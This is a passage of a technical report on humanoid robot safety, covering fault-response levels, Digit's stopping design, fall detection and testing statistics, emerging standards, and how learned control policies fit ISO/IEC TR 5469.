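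Prather and Keller sketch a similar zone, with a radius equal to the robot's height and a shape that depends on its current velocity. They offer it as an example design, not a proposed requirement. Even the circle with a 2.72 m radius covers 23 m². For comparison, an Agility executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) complained of having to surround each robot with a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls, which would enclose 19 m² if the figures are in feet.

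### Five levels of fault behaviour

A robot can respond to a fault in better ways than collapsing. Prather and Keller propose a scale from 0 to 4 for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The scale is an example for future committees to work from. The last column of the table below adds what each response requires.

| Level | What the robot does | What must still work |
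|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to all components at once | The circuit that cuts the power |
| 1 | Applies brakes to absorb the energy of its movement | The brakes, and their power supply if they need one |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Power, joints, and a computer that can run the movement |
| 3 | Observes its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state | All of the above, plus sensors that detect people and software that plans the move |
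| 3-1 | Does the same even after losing its main power source | As for level 3, with a reserve supply for the joints |
| 4 | Always operates so that a failure or collapse will not endanger anyone | Nothing after the fault, but sensing and planning at every moment before it |

Level 0 leads to the fall calculated above. The outcome at level 1 depends on the brakes. If they lock the joints, the robot becomes rigid and a 50 N push can tip it over. Brakes that slip under load could let the knees fold slowly and absorb some of the fall's energy, but they would not control which way the robot leans.

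Curling up, at level 2, makes any remaining fall less dangerous. If the average humanoid folds to half its height before it tips over, the remaining fall releases about 260 J, the head lands at 4.9 m/s instead of 6.9 m/s, and the danger radius shrinks to about 0.8 m. The legs have to absorb the other half of the energy. A controlled descent takes longer than the 0.29 s the centre of mass would need to drop that far in free fall. The robot also curls up without checking its surroundings, so it might trap the hand of a worker who was passing it a box.

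A robot at level 3 could wait for the worker to pull back, or sit down in the other direction. This is the most useful response if everything works, but it depends on the most equipment. The reserve supply at level 3-1 may be one of the easier parts, because sitting down uses only about 0.6 watt-hours if it takes a kilowatt for two seconds. However, the supply must deliver that power at once, over wiring that the original fault has not damaged.

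At Level 4, by contrast, the robot prepares for a collapse before anything fails. In the study group's example, it always holds a pose from which it would fall away from a person. This is hard with people on both sides, and the robot's task can also make it difficult. When Digit 5 holds its maximum load of 50 lb half a metre in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves about 7 cm toward the person taking the load, unless the robot leans back.

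The study group would classify each robot by the highest level it can achieve, even if it sometimes performs at a lower one. That could be misleading in a risk assessment, because a level 3 robot that needs its main battery to sit down will behave like a level 0 robot when the battery fails. The integrator has to plan for that case.

### How Digit stops

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when it lost contact with the controller.

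It is sound practice for an arm to stop when the signal disappears, because a broken cable then has the same effect as pressing the stop button. But Digit fell when a communication fault triggered the same kind of stop.

Agility then moved the safety controller into the robot, where it can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which Digit can carry out even when communication fails. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) lists three further details:

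- the safety controller provides safety functions at PL d;
- the robot has an emergency stop button on its body;
- a safety protocol carries stop signals and sensor data between its devices.

The PL d rating covers safety functions such as detecting a stop signal and removing power at the end. Between the two, Digit must stay upright, which requires sensing, planning and control of the whole body. Prather and Keller point out that these abilities are much harder to express as a performance level, because success also depends on the robot's posture and the floor.

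Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people either. It kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers whenever their movement or stability posed a risk. At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, said of the industry as a whole, "We don't even have the basic", meaning a red button that stops the robot. Wise added that mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are meant to touch things (Tech Briefs, 2025). A humanoid therefore cannot stop for every nearby object.

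#### Sitting down before a person arrives

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and designed it to work without barriers. The company is aiming for cooperative safety, in which people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance and do not handle the same object at the same time. According to Claims Journal, Digit 5 uses cameras or other sensors and AI software to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down if necessary. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

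The fall calculation explains this movement. The robot lowers itself by most of its height while its motors, battery and software still work. If one of them then fails while the person is standing next to the robot, it has much less distance to fall.

Sitting down takes time, which the separation distance has to include. Suppose the robot halts as before and then needs one second to sit. The person walks toward it for 1.4 s in total and covers 2.24 m. Adding the robot's own travel and the allowances from the earlier example gives

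2.24 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 2.69 m.

This is almost the same as the 2.72 m needed to leave room for a fall, but now the person can walk right up to the robot. If Digit 5 detects the person closer than that, for example at a blind corner, the person may be close enough for the robot to fall on them while it is still sitting down. Sitting also interrupts the work, so a robot beside a busy aisle might spend much of its shift sitting.

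Agility has also added protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a hand-held stop device from FORT Robotics and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. Site sensors could detect a person at the blind corner before the robot can see them. A hand-held stop is useful only if pressing it starts a controlled stop rather than a fall.

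### Research on controlled falling

Designers can't prevent every fall, so several research groups are teaching humanoids to fall better. Earlier methods calculated a movement that reduced the impact speed or spread the energy over several contacts. Recent work mostly uses learned policies, which are neural networks trained to control the robot.

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a humanoid with soft protectors that learned to turn during a fall so that the padded areas hit the ground first. Ordinary trial-and-error training often failed to find a stable solution, but training worked when the robot had example movements to imitate. In forward falls, the robot then used its knees and arms to absorb energy and slowed down more smoothly. The researchers say the method will need larger and more varied sets of examples to work reliably in other situations.

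According to *SafeFall* (2025), earlier methods with fixed falling strategies cope badly with the variety of real falls, particularly when the robot switches to them abruptly from its normal control. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) avoids this problem by using one policy to prevent a fall, soften the impact and get up again.

Most of this research aims to protect the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that people who fall protect the head and neck first and may sacrifice an arm or leg. For a commercial robot, any broken part means downtime and repair costs, so the training rewards falls that limit damage to every part.

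That goal can conflict with the safety of bystanders. Falling forward onto padded knees and arms may damage the robot least but be the most dangerous way to fall for someone standing in front of it. If the training counts only damage to the robot, it could reward landing on a person, because a person is softer than a concrete floor. A falling policy for workplaces would need data on where people are and would have to put their safety ahead of the robot's. It would also have to act quickly, because from a lean of 5°, the rod in the fall calculation reaches a person one metre away in about 0.9 s.

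### When the stop depends on the faulty part

Cutting the power works even if all the motion software has failed, but the robot falls. A powered stop can keep it upright only if its balancing software still works, and a fault in that software may be the reason for the stop.

How serious this is depends on the fault. If a technician types a wrong coordinate and the humanoid walks toward the wrong shelf, its balance control is probably fine, and a powered stop should work. If the software misjudges how far the body is leaning, the stop will use the same wrong estimate and may make the robot fall. If a knee motor breaks, the robot could fall even if its software works perfectly.

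The safeguards for powered stops on arms do not make these stops safe on a humanoid. Suppose a timer cuts a humanoid's power two seconds after the stop begins, and a bug keeps it walking at 1 m/s until then. It would walk 2 m, lose power and fall up to 1.63 m further, so it could hit someone standing 3.6 m away. Monitoring the deceleration is safer than using a timer on an arm, but on a humanoid it could cut the power as soon as the robot stumbles slightly, making it fall.

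A stop signal can also arrive at any point in a stride. Writing about industrial robots in general, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an action midway can create risks of its own, and recommends testing by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments. For a humanoid, this would mean triggering stops on one foot, on a slope and with a full load, since a test while standing still would miss the hardest cases.

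#### Comparing the answers

Designers can try to make the stop independent of the faulty software, or they can make a fall impossible or harmless. The table compares four ways to stop the robot.

| Fault | Powered stop by the motion software | Separate stopping controller | Locked joints | Base that is stable without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong task command | Should work | Should work | Robot may topple | Robot stays up |
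| Error in the balance software | Robot may fall | Can work with its own sensors and code | Robot may topple | Robot stays up |
| Failed leg motor | Robot may fall | Robot may fall | Robot may topple | No legs to fail |
| Loss of main power | Robot falls without a reserve supply | Robot falls without a reserve supply | Robot may topple | Robot stays up |

A separate stopping controller would take over the legs and lower the robot to a sitting position. It would have only this one task, but it would still be far more complex than a speed monitor. It would need its own measurement of the body's tilt and an estimate of the load, and it would have to take control in the middle of a movement it had not planned. *SafeFall* warns about this kind of abrupt switch.

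A high performance level would also be hard to reach with its hardware. Cutting the power only requires the safety system to keep the motors from turning, but sitting down requires the motors to work. Suppose the robot has six joints in each leg, and each joint fails at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the illustrative rate used earlier for a drive circuit. If sitting down requires all twelve joints, their combined failure rate is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the band for PL c even without counting the sensors and the controller. The rate would be lower for a robot that could sit down safely with one failed joint.

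Mechanical locks are most useful once the robot is sitting or kneeling. They can then hold it in place without power, and if they are stronger than the motors, a software fault cannot make it stand up.

A wide, statically stable base solves more of the problem than any other measure. If the base reached 30 cm from the centre of mass instead of 10 cm, tipping the average humanoid would take a push of about 150 N, and mounting the batteries low would raise that figure further. The robot could then stop like other mobile machines, although it could still tip over on a ramp or with a heavy load held far out. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar machines on wheels. The wheels must form a stable base, because a robot balancing on two wheels also falls without power. Wheeled robots generally can't climb stairs or step over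 obstacles, but a buyer with a flat warehouse floor should ask whether the robot needs legs.

Lower mass reduces the energy of the fall but not the speed. To stay within the arm limits when its head hits a person's chest at 3.2 m/s, a robot of average height would have to weigh less than 1 kg. Padding alone would not be enough either, because even an ideal pad that pushed back with a constant 280 N would have to compress by about 26 cm to absorb the blow. Prather and Keller mention air bags, a low centre of gravity and overhead gantries as other physical measures. A gantry could hold the robot up by a cable, but only in the area it covers.

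Exclusion zones keep people away from a falling robot but do not prevent or soften the fall. A zone that moves with the robot depends on sensors detecting every person in time and on the robot then stopping or sitting down. A fence does not depend on the robot's software, provided that it is far enough away or strong enough to stop a falling machine.

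## Measuring and proving that a robot will stay upright

Fences can protect people from a falling humanoid, as can a rule that the robot sits down whenever someone approaches, but both limit the work it can do. Before people can safely walk past a standing humanoid, its maker has to show that it very rarely falls. Engineers have not yet agreed on how to show this.

### How a humanoid keeps its balance

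Balance software repeats the same loop many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the joint angles, the tilt and acceleration of the body and, on many robots, the forces under the feet.
2. The software combines these measurements into a state estimate, which includes the position and speed of the centre of mass.
3. It compares the estimate with the support polygon.
4. It corrects the movement by pressing harder with the toes or heels, swinging the hips or arms, or taking a step.

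A robot can fall even while its centre of mass is above its feet, if it is moving too fast to stop there. Engineers therefore calculate the capture point, the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model that keeps the centre of mass at a constant height h, a robot moving at speed v has its capture point ahead of its centre of mass by

d = v√(h/g).

For the average humanoid in the previous section, h is 0.815 m. When its centre of mass is moving forward at 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 14 cm ahead of it. The toes reach only 10 cm ahead, so the ankles cannot stop the robot and it has to step. The capture point keeps moving away until the foot lands, so a robot that reacts slowly can fall after a modest push. Even if the robot presses its toes into the floor throughout, the foot has to land 22 cm ahead of where the centre of mass started if it lands after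 0.3 s, and 45 cm ahead if it lands after 0.6 s.

The margin of stability is the distance from the capture point to the edge of the support polygon. At 0.3 m/s, the average humanoid has a margin of about 1 cm and can still stop without stepping.

### When balance becomes a safety function

A fall in an empty hall damages only the robot, but when someone is within reach, a failure of balance control immediately increases the risk of injury. That makes balance control a safety function under ISO 12100. Prather and Keller also place balance-related actions within functional safety. Designers can leave an arm's motion software without a safety rating because the safety controller can always stop the arm, but a standing humanoid's motion software also protects people by keeping the robot from falling.

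Existing standards have few requirements for stability. According to Prather and Keller, the American standard R15.08-1 requires a mobile robot to remain stable while it travels, but the only cause of tipping it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. ISO 13482, for service robots, refers designers to stability tests for wheelchairs.

### Why failure rates describe balance poorly

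Prather and Keller accept PL and SIL, with their hourly failure rates, for relatively simple functions but argue that these measures do not suit balance. Whether a robot recovers from a push depends on its posture, its load, the floor and the push itself, so they consider a success rate more informative than an hourly failure rate.

Suppose a humanoid recovers from 99.9 percent of disturbances, such as knocks and slips. In a busy aisle with two disturbances an hour, it falls once every 500 hours on average. In a quiet aisle with one every 100 hours, it falls once every 100,000 hours. The same robot's hourly fall rate therefore differs by a factor of 200 between the two aisles. PL d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To keep falls below that rate in the busy aisle, the robot would have to recover from all but one in two million disturbances.

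Hardware and software failures are also hard to separate. A slightly worn ankle joint may respond a few hundredths of a second late. Software tuned for a new joint might then overcorrect, even though the joint and the code would each pass a separate test. Adding up component failure rates, as designers do for a protective stop, would miss this interaction.

PL and SIL are still useful for a humanoid, because a sensor or motor can fail at random and a designer needs to know how often. But that rate is only a lower limit on how often the robot falls, unless the robot can stay up despite the failure.

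### Falling with nothing broken

A humanoid carrying a crate that blocks its view of the floor could slip on a strip of plastic wrap, take a recovery step onto more wrap, and fall on a worker. This could happen even if every sensor, motor and line of code works as designed. It is a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system's perception or behaviour is not good enough for the situation.

Carmakers faced this problem with driver assistance systems, which can misread a scene without any component failing. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. Prather and Keller point to these standards as a model for humanoids, and note that this kind of analysis is still uncommon in robotics.

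In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency, such as the plastic wrap in the humanoid's case. Developers look for these conditions in advance, then improve the system or restrict its use. They test the system in the hazardous situations they know about and search for others, for example through long trials in varied surroundings. After release, they monitor the system for conditions they missed.

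At the warehouse, the maker could add a camera below the crate, train the robot to recover on slippery floors, or ban it from areas where people unwrap pallets. The method is limited because nobody can list every triggering condition. It also leaves developers to justify how much remaining risk is acceptable, so a standard for humanoids would still need to set a target. Stopping safely is also easier for a car, which can usually brake when it detects a problem, than for a humanoid, which has to keep its balance.

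### The case for rating simpler functions

A designer who accepts these arguments can still rely on safety-rated functions by rating something simpler than balance, such as a speed cap. If the safety controller keeps the average humanoid's body below 0.3 m/s, the capture point does not move past the robot's toes when it is standing upright. A push that adds 0.2 m/s would still force the robot to step, so the cap makes falls less likely but does not rule them out.

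Even this function is harder to build on a humanoid than on an arm. An arm's base is bolted down, so the safety controller can calculate the tool's speed from the joint angles. The same calculation on a humanoid assumes that the foot on the floor is not moving, so it gives the wrong speed when the foot slips.

A fall detector is another candidate. It could be as simple as two independent tilt sensors that set off an alarm or an air bag. A lower tilt threshold gives an earlier warning but causes more false alarms. In the previous section's model, a robot that starts to topple from a lean of 5° reaches a person one metre away in about 0.9 s. A humanoid might lean that far while lifting a box, so the designer might set the threshold at 15°, which leaves only about 0.3 s. An air bag could inflate in that time, but the person could hardly get away.

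Learned detectors are designed to warn of a fall earlier. *Standing Tall* (2025) deals with classifying a two-legged robot's falls and predicting the lead time before them. *SafeFall* uses a small neural network that runs alongside the normal controller and takes over only when it predicts that the robot cannot recover. Its protective movement reduced peak contact forces on the robot by 68.3 percent compared with an unprotected fall.

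The detector's reported false-alarm rate is 0.06 percent. The number of false alarms on a working robot depends on how often the detector makes a decision. At one decision a second, there would be about two an hour, each of which would send a healthy robot to the floor.

Rating the fall detector would show that it reliably sends its signal, but not that the fall is harmless. Rated safety functions may be most useful for making safety depend less on balance. If a function at PL d keeps people out of the fall zone whenever the robot is standing, the risk assessment no longer has to rely on the robot staying upright. The robot's maker then needs evidence about falls only if it wants to let people come closer.

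### How many hours of testing it takes

The most direct evidence is a long record without falls. If falls occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that still gives a 5 percent chance of a clean record satisfies

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T ≈ 3/T.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a maker needs about 3 million hours without a fall. Each fall raises the requirement:

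| Falls during the test | 95% upper bound | Hours needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/T | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/T | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/T | 6.3 million |

According to Claims Journal, Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours and work at nine customer sites. The article doesn't say how many times they fell. Even if none had fallen, the upper bound would be 3/65,000, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵ falls per hour. This is about one fall every 22,000 hours, and nearly 50 times the upper limit for PL d. A fleet of 150 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need five years to reach the 3 million hours without a fall that would bring the bound down to that limit.

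The hours also have to come from comparable conditions. Agility's earlier robots worked behind barriers, so nobody could bump into them or step into their path. Digit 5 has a new leg design and carries heavier loads, so its predecessors' record is weak evidence of how often it will fall. A major software update raises the same problem, because the robot may then fall in situations it used to handle.

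A maker could argue for a more lenient target, since a fall can only hurt someone within reach. If someone is in reach 1 percent of the time, a rate of 10⁻⁴ falls per hour means 10⁻⁶ falls per hour near a person. Showing 10⁻⁴ takes only 30,000 hours. However, this assumes people don't affect the robot's balance, and a worker who bumps into it or takes a box from it can make it fall. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 already accounts for exposure, so a designer who has used exposure to lower the required level cannot count it again.

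#### What companies and laboratories have published

Published data from 2025 and 2026 cover working hours more fully than falls. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of the American company's second humanoid at a car plant. The robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and took an estimated 1.2 million steps. Its listed results include the parts it loaded but not its falls. Even if it never fell, the upper bound on its fall rate would be 2.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per step. At the same walking pace, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would mean one fall in almost a billion steps.

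*HODAgent* (2026) describes a fall during a navigation trial. The height of the robot's base dropped from 79 cm to 10 cm, and the fall detector ended the trial before the robot reached its second destination. A single case doesn't give a fall rate, but it shows that a robot can record its own falls automatically.

In May 2026, the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2026) published test results for the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. The tests included movement along different paths on a ramp. The institute reported good self-stabilisation but gave no fall rate. It also measured collision forces above 500 N, which exceed even the 440 N limit for a free impact on the thigh. The results apply to a robot delivered in May 2025 with firmware version 1.04.

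None of these figures lets a buyer calculate how often a humanoid falls at work. To make that possible, a company would have to publish the number of falls along with the operating hours, software version, type of floor, loads and number of people nearby. It would also have to count the times a cable or an attendant caught the robot.

### Ways to need fewer hours

Ten thousand simulated robots running at normal speed would accumulate 3 million hours in 12.5 days. NVIDIA, whose chips Agility uses for training, says Agility also runs Digit's control policy in a second simulator. The two simulators calculate contact with the ground differently, so a policy that works in only one of them probably relies on an error in that simulator's physics.

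It is hard to show that the simulation matches reality. Suppose engineers push a real robot 300 times and the simulator correctly predicts each time whether it falls. By the same calculation as before, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1 percent of such cases. Simulated hours therefore cannot prove a rate of one in a million by themselves, and a simulator that doesn't include plastic wrap on the floor will never reveal that hazard. Simulation is better suited to finding the pushes and postures most likely to topple the robot, so engineers can test those on the real machine.

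Stress tests save time by creating disturbances that are rare in normal work. If a robot takes 3,000 pushes without falling, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its fall rate is one fall per 1,000 pushes. At one push a minute, the test takes 50 hours. If pushes this hard happen in the workplace once every 1,000 hours, they should cause less than one fall per million hours.

Push tests work only if someone knows how often and how hard people bump into the robot. Slips and trips need separate tests. The number of test conditions also grows quickly, since five floors, five slopes, five loads, five postures and eight push directions make 5,000 combinations. Testing each with 3,000 pushes, at one push a minute, would take about 28 years. A laboratory would have to choose the worst cases and assume that the others are easier.

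The robots may not last that long either. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes hardware breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs as persistent bottlenecks. Replacing worn parts during a test also makes it unclear whether the results still describe one robot.

Operating limits reduce what the maker has to prove. If the robot may work only on dry, level concrete with loads up to 10 kg, the maker no longer has to cover most combinations of conditions. The limits then have to be enforced. A load sensor can detect a heavy crate, but a puddle is harder to detect. Prather and Keller suggest that a robot could switch to a fallback safe state when it enters conditions where its stability is less well proven. For a humanoid, this might mean sitting down before it reaches the wet floor.

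They also distinguish between showing that a robot can do a task safely and guaranteeing that it will. To guarantee this, they suggest building stability limits into the controller, so that it rejects any movement from which it predicts the robot could not recover. This check is only as reliable as the state estimate and the model of the robot, so both would need validation as well.

### The proposed tests

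Prather and Keller give six examples of tests for a humanoid that picks up, moves and puts down loads in an ordinary industrial workplace:

| Test | What the robot does | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Holds a pose on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces under pushes and pulls | Largest force or torque withstood, sway angle, recovery time |
| Walking | Crosses these surfaces and avoids obstacles | Speed, variation in steps, stumbles and falls, energy use |
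| Carrying | Stands and moves with loads of different weight, size and centre of mass | Largest load, stability margin, tasks completed, fall rate |
| Manipulation | Picks, places and assembles parts while resisting the forces involved | Accuracy, time, stability margin, force limits |
| Fall recovery | Loses its balance or falls on purpose, then tries to reach a safe state | Success rate, recovery time, impact forces, final pose |
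| Contact with people | Hands over an object or guides a person | Contact forces, stability margin, ratings of comfort and safety |

The fall recovery test is the most relevant to bystanders because it assumes that the robot will sometimes fall. But as described, it does not measure how far the robot reaches or which way it falls. Prather and Keller suggest elsewhere that a push test could show whether a robot can fall away from people, which would fill part of this gap.

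The tests have no pass marks yet. The study group would let these vary with the application, so a robot in a public place might need to withstand harder pushes than one among trained workers. The group also warns that nobody has shown that good test results predict equally good performance at work, particularly when a robot performs several tasks at once.

Most measures of the stability margin, including the capture point, describe only the present moment. A robot standing still beside a shelf may have a comfortable margin until it lifts a heavy box at arm's length. Prather and Keller therefore want measures that predict the margin over the whole planned movement. A robot could calculate such a measure while working and skip the lift if the predicted margin was too small.

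#### Pushing a robot the same way twice

For decades, researchers tested legged robots by pushing them by hand, kicking them or swinging balls at them. Such tests are hard to compare because no two pushes are the same. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a linear impactor, a machine that other fields already use to deliver repeatable blows. The researchers struck Digit from the front with a pneumatic impactor while it walked in place, and compared three controllers, one of them commercial.

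A test machine would need to deliver an impulse of 33 newton-seconds, for example 330 N for a tenth of a second, to push a humanoid of average mass (66 kg) from rest to 0.5 m/s. A standard could specify this impulse, the height of the push and the robot's posture so that another laboratory could repeat the test. The results would apply only to that kind of push. A robot that withstands a push to the chest while walking in place may fall if someone bumps its shoulder while it is in mid-stride.

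### Where the test standards stand

Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* proposes splitting the work between two groups. ASTM International, a standards body known for its test methods, would work with the IEEE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on measuring stability. ISO and ANSI would set rules for how a robot must behave when it becomes unstable.

ASTM proposed a push test for legged robots in June 2023. The proposal's technical contact is Bowen Weng, the lead researcher in the impactor study, who defines stability in this context as "walking without falling-over" (ASTM, 2023). More than two years later, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* still listed this proposal as its only project and had no published standards. The contents list of ASTM's May 2026 robotics volume includes no test for legged robots either, though it does include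 a test of how likely a person wearing an exoskeleton is to fall after stumbling (ASTM, 2026).

In April 2026, NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* proposed a broader comparison using basic movement and handling tasks, mostly adapted from NIST's earlier test methods. NIST plans to give the equipment to some American manufacturers and test centres, and is still asking them which tasks to include. In The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026), Prather says there is still "no agreed-upon way to measure" what these robots can do. NIST intends to publish combined results under data-sharing agreements with the manufacturers, so buyers may not learn how a particular robot performed. The tasks test only minimum abilities, and completing them would not show that a robot is safe near people.

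Other published tests could partly help. Prather and Keller count more than 20 ASTM test methods for emergency-response robots, many of which would suit humanoids with some changes. The five-year European project EUROBench also developed balance tests, but none had entered a standard by September 2025.

The scope of ISO 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, excludes robots with actively controlled stability, so the standard will not provide a balance test. It leaves those robots to ISO 25785-1, for which ISO has a separate working group. ISO 26058-1 could therefore cover a humanoid torso on a stable wheeled base, but not the same torso on two legs. It is a working draft of a type-C standard, and its comment period has closed.

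## Learned control software and AI person detection

Digit 5 depends on machine learning in two places. A trained neural network, called a learned policy, controls the robot's movement, and AI software detects people so that the robot can stop or sit down. Either could cause an injury, but standards and law treat them differently. Designers already assume that motion software, which includes the policy, will fail. The detector is part of a safety function, so if it misses a person, the robot will not stop or sit down.

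### Why a learned policy can act violently

A policy of this kind takes in sensor readings, such as the joint angles and the tilt of the body, and outputs a target angle for each joint, often about 50 times a second. Developers train it in simulation rather than writing its rules by hand. They reward it for staying upright or finishing a task, and adjust the network's weights until it scores well. Training shapes the output only for situations similar to those it covered. In any other situation the network still outputs target angles, but they may make no sense.

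In training, a humanoid's walking policy could always change the body's tilt by pressing down with a foot. If technicians start the policy while the robot hangs from a gantry, its feet touch nothing and this correction has no effect. The policy may then make a larger correction, which takes the robot even further from the conditions in its training. This may be why a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashed about while suspended in 2025.

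The joint drives can turn a bad target into a fast movement within a fraction of a second. Many of them work like a spring, with a torque proportional to the gap between the target angle and the actual one:

τ = k(θ_target − θ)

A straight arm 0.6 m long that weighs 4 kg has a moment of inertia of 0.48 kg·m² about the shoulder. With k = 100 Nm per radian and no damping, a sudden jump of 0.5 radians (29°) in the target would bring the hand to 4.3 m/s in 0.11 s. Under the contact model used earlier, the limit for an arm this light hitting a person's chest is about 1.6 m/s. Damping in real drives lowers the peak speed, but in this example a single bad output lasting a tenth of a second is enough to cause the movement.

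### Why code review does not find the problem

The program that runs a neural network is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Checking that every line is correct does not show how the robot will behave, because its behaviour depends on the network's weights. A modest control network with 60 inputs, 20 outputs and hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units has about 198,000 weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "do not swing the arm near a person".

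The usual coverage tests are just as uninformative. The network's first input meets the requirement to execute every statement, since the program runs the same statements for any sensor data.

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, described these difficulties in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Its introduction, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), says that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases. More data do not necessarily help, because extra examples of common situations can bias the model away from rare but critical ones. For example, a million more hours of practice on dry concrete may not help a walking policy handle plastic wrap.

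### What an independent monitor can contain

An arm's safety controller enforces the same limits on a learned policy as on any other motion software, so it can contain most violent movements. Movements that stay within the limits are harder to deal with. Suppose a learned policy at the bench has to push parts into position, and a worker leaves a 20 kg crate on the bench, which never happened in training. The policy treats the crate as a part and pushes it toward the worker. The crate is 40 cm long, its weight is evenly spread, and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, so sliding it takes a force of

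0.3 × 20 × 9.81 ≈ 59 N.

| Monitor | Limit | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 250 mm/s | Pushes at 100 mm/s |
| Contact force | 140 N | Pushes with 59 N |
| Safety plane | Edge of the bench | Stays at least 20 cm inside it |

The crate tips off the bench when its middle passes the edge, while the tool behind it is still 20 cm from the edge. From a bench 0.9 m high, the crate lands at 4.2 m/s with about 177 J of energy, possibly on the worker's feet. No monitor reacts, because none of them measures what happens to the crate. A raised lip along the edge of the bench would prevent this accident whatever the policy did. The integrator has to find such hazards in the risk assessment, which is harder when nobody can list what the policy might do.

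### Handing control to a simpler controller

Engineers can also run a learned controller alongside a simple, verified one. Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller operates the machine while a monitor checks the machine's state. If the machine nears a state from which the simple controller could not recover, the monitor switches to the simple controller. Only the monitor and the simple controller then have to be trustworthy. TR 5469 has clauses on this kind of switching and on supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits.

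On an arm, the simple controller can be little more than a brake. The arm can stop in almost any posture, so the region of recovery is large and easy to calculate.

A humanoid's region is much smaller. Suppose the simple controller can only stand still. It can then save the average humanoid only if the capture point is no further forward than the toes, 10 cm ahead. While the foot presses on the floor at a point p, the capture point ξ moves as

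ξ(t) = p + (ξ₀ − p)e^(t/T), with T = √(h/g) ≈ 0.29 s.

Suppose the switch takes 0.1 s, and during that time the faulty policy drives the body forward by pressing on the heels, 5 cm behind the centre of mass. ξ stays within 10 cm only if it starts no more than 5.6 cm ahead of the centre of mass. That corresponds to a forward speed of about 0.19 m/s, so a controller that only keeps the robot standing cannot take over from even a slow walk.

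The backup controller has to be able to step, so it needs data on where both feet are and what the floor is like. It is then no longer simple, and verifying it raises most of the same problems as verifying the original. Switching to the backup earlier gives it more room to recover, but more often interrupts a robot that is working properly.

Developers could instead limit how quickly each joint target may change. This works well on an arm, but on a humanoid it can also block a fast step needed to prevent a fall.

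### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 distinguishes AI inside a safety function from ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The report's catalogue entry, ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also lists using AI to develop safety functions. TR 5469 divides these uses into levels by how much the AI affects safety. The robot examples in the table are illustrations.

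| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network detects a person and triggers a stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in a safety sensor |
| B1, B2 | A development tool, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions | A network proposes tests for the safety controller |
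| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned policy moves an arm and sometimes triggers its protective stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network counts finished parts |

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read might qualify. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties the system needs and have methods for achieving them. A person detector with fixed weights and a narrow, well-described task might reach this class. For Class III, no such set of methods is known, and there is no accepted way to reduce risk sufficiently when this technology is used at level A1.

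A learned policy's level on this scale can depend on the machine it controls. On an arm, the policy belongs at level C because the safety controller can stop it. On a humanoid standing next to someone, the balance policy keeps the robot from falling on them, so there is a good case for level A1.

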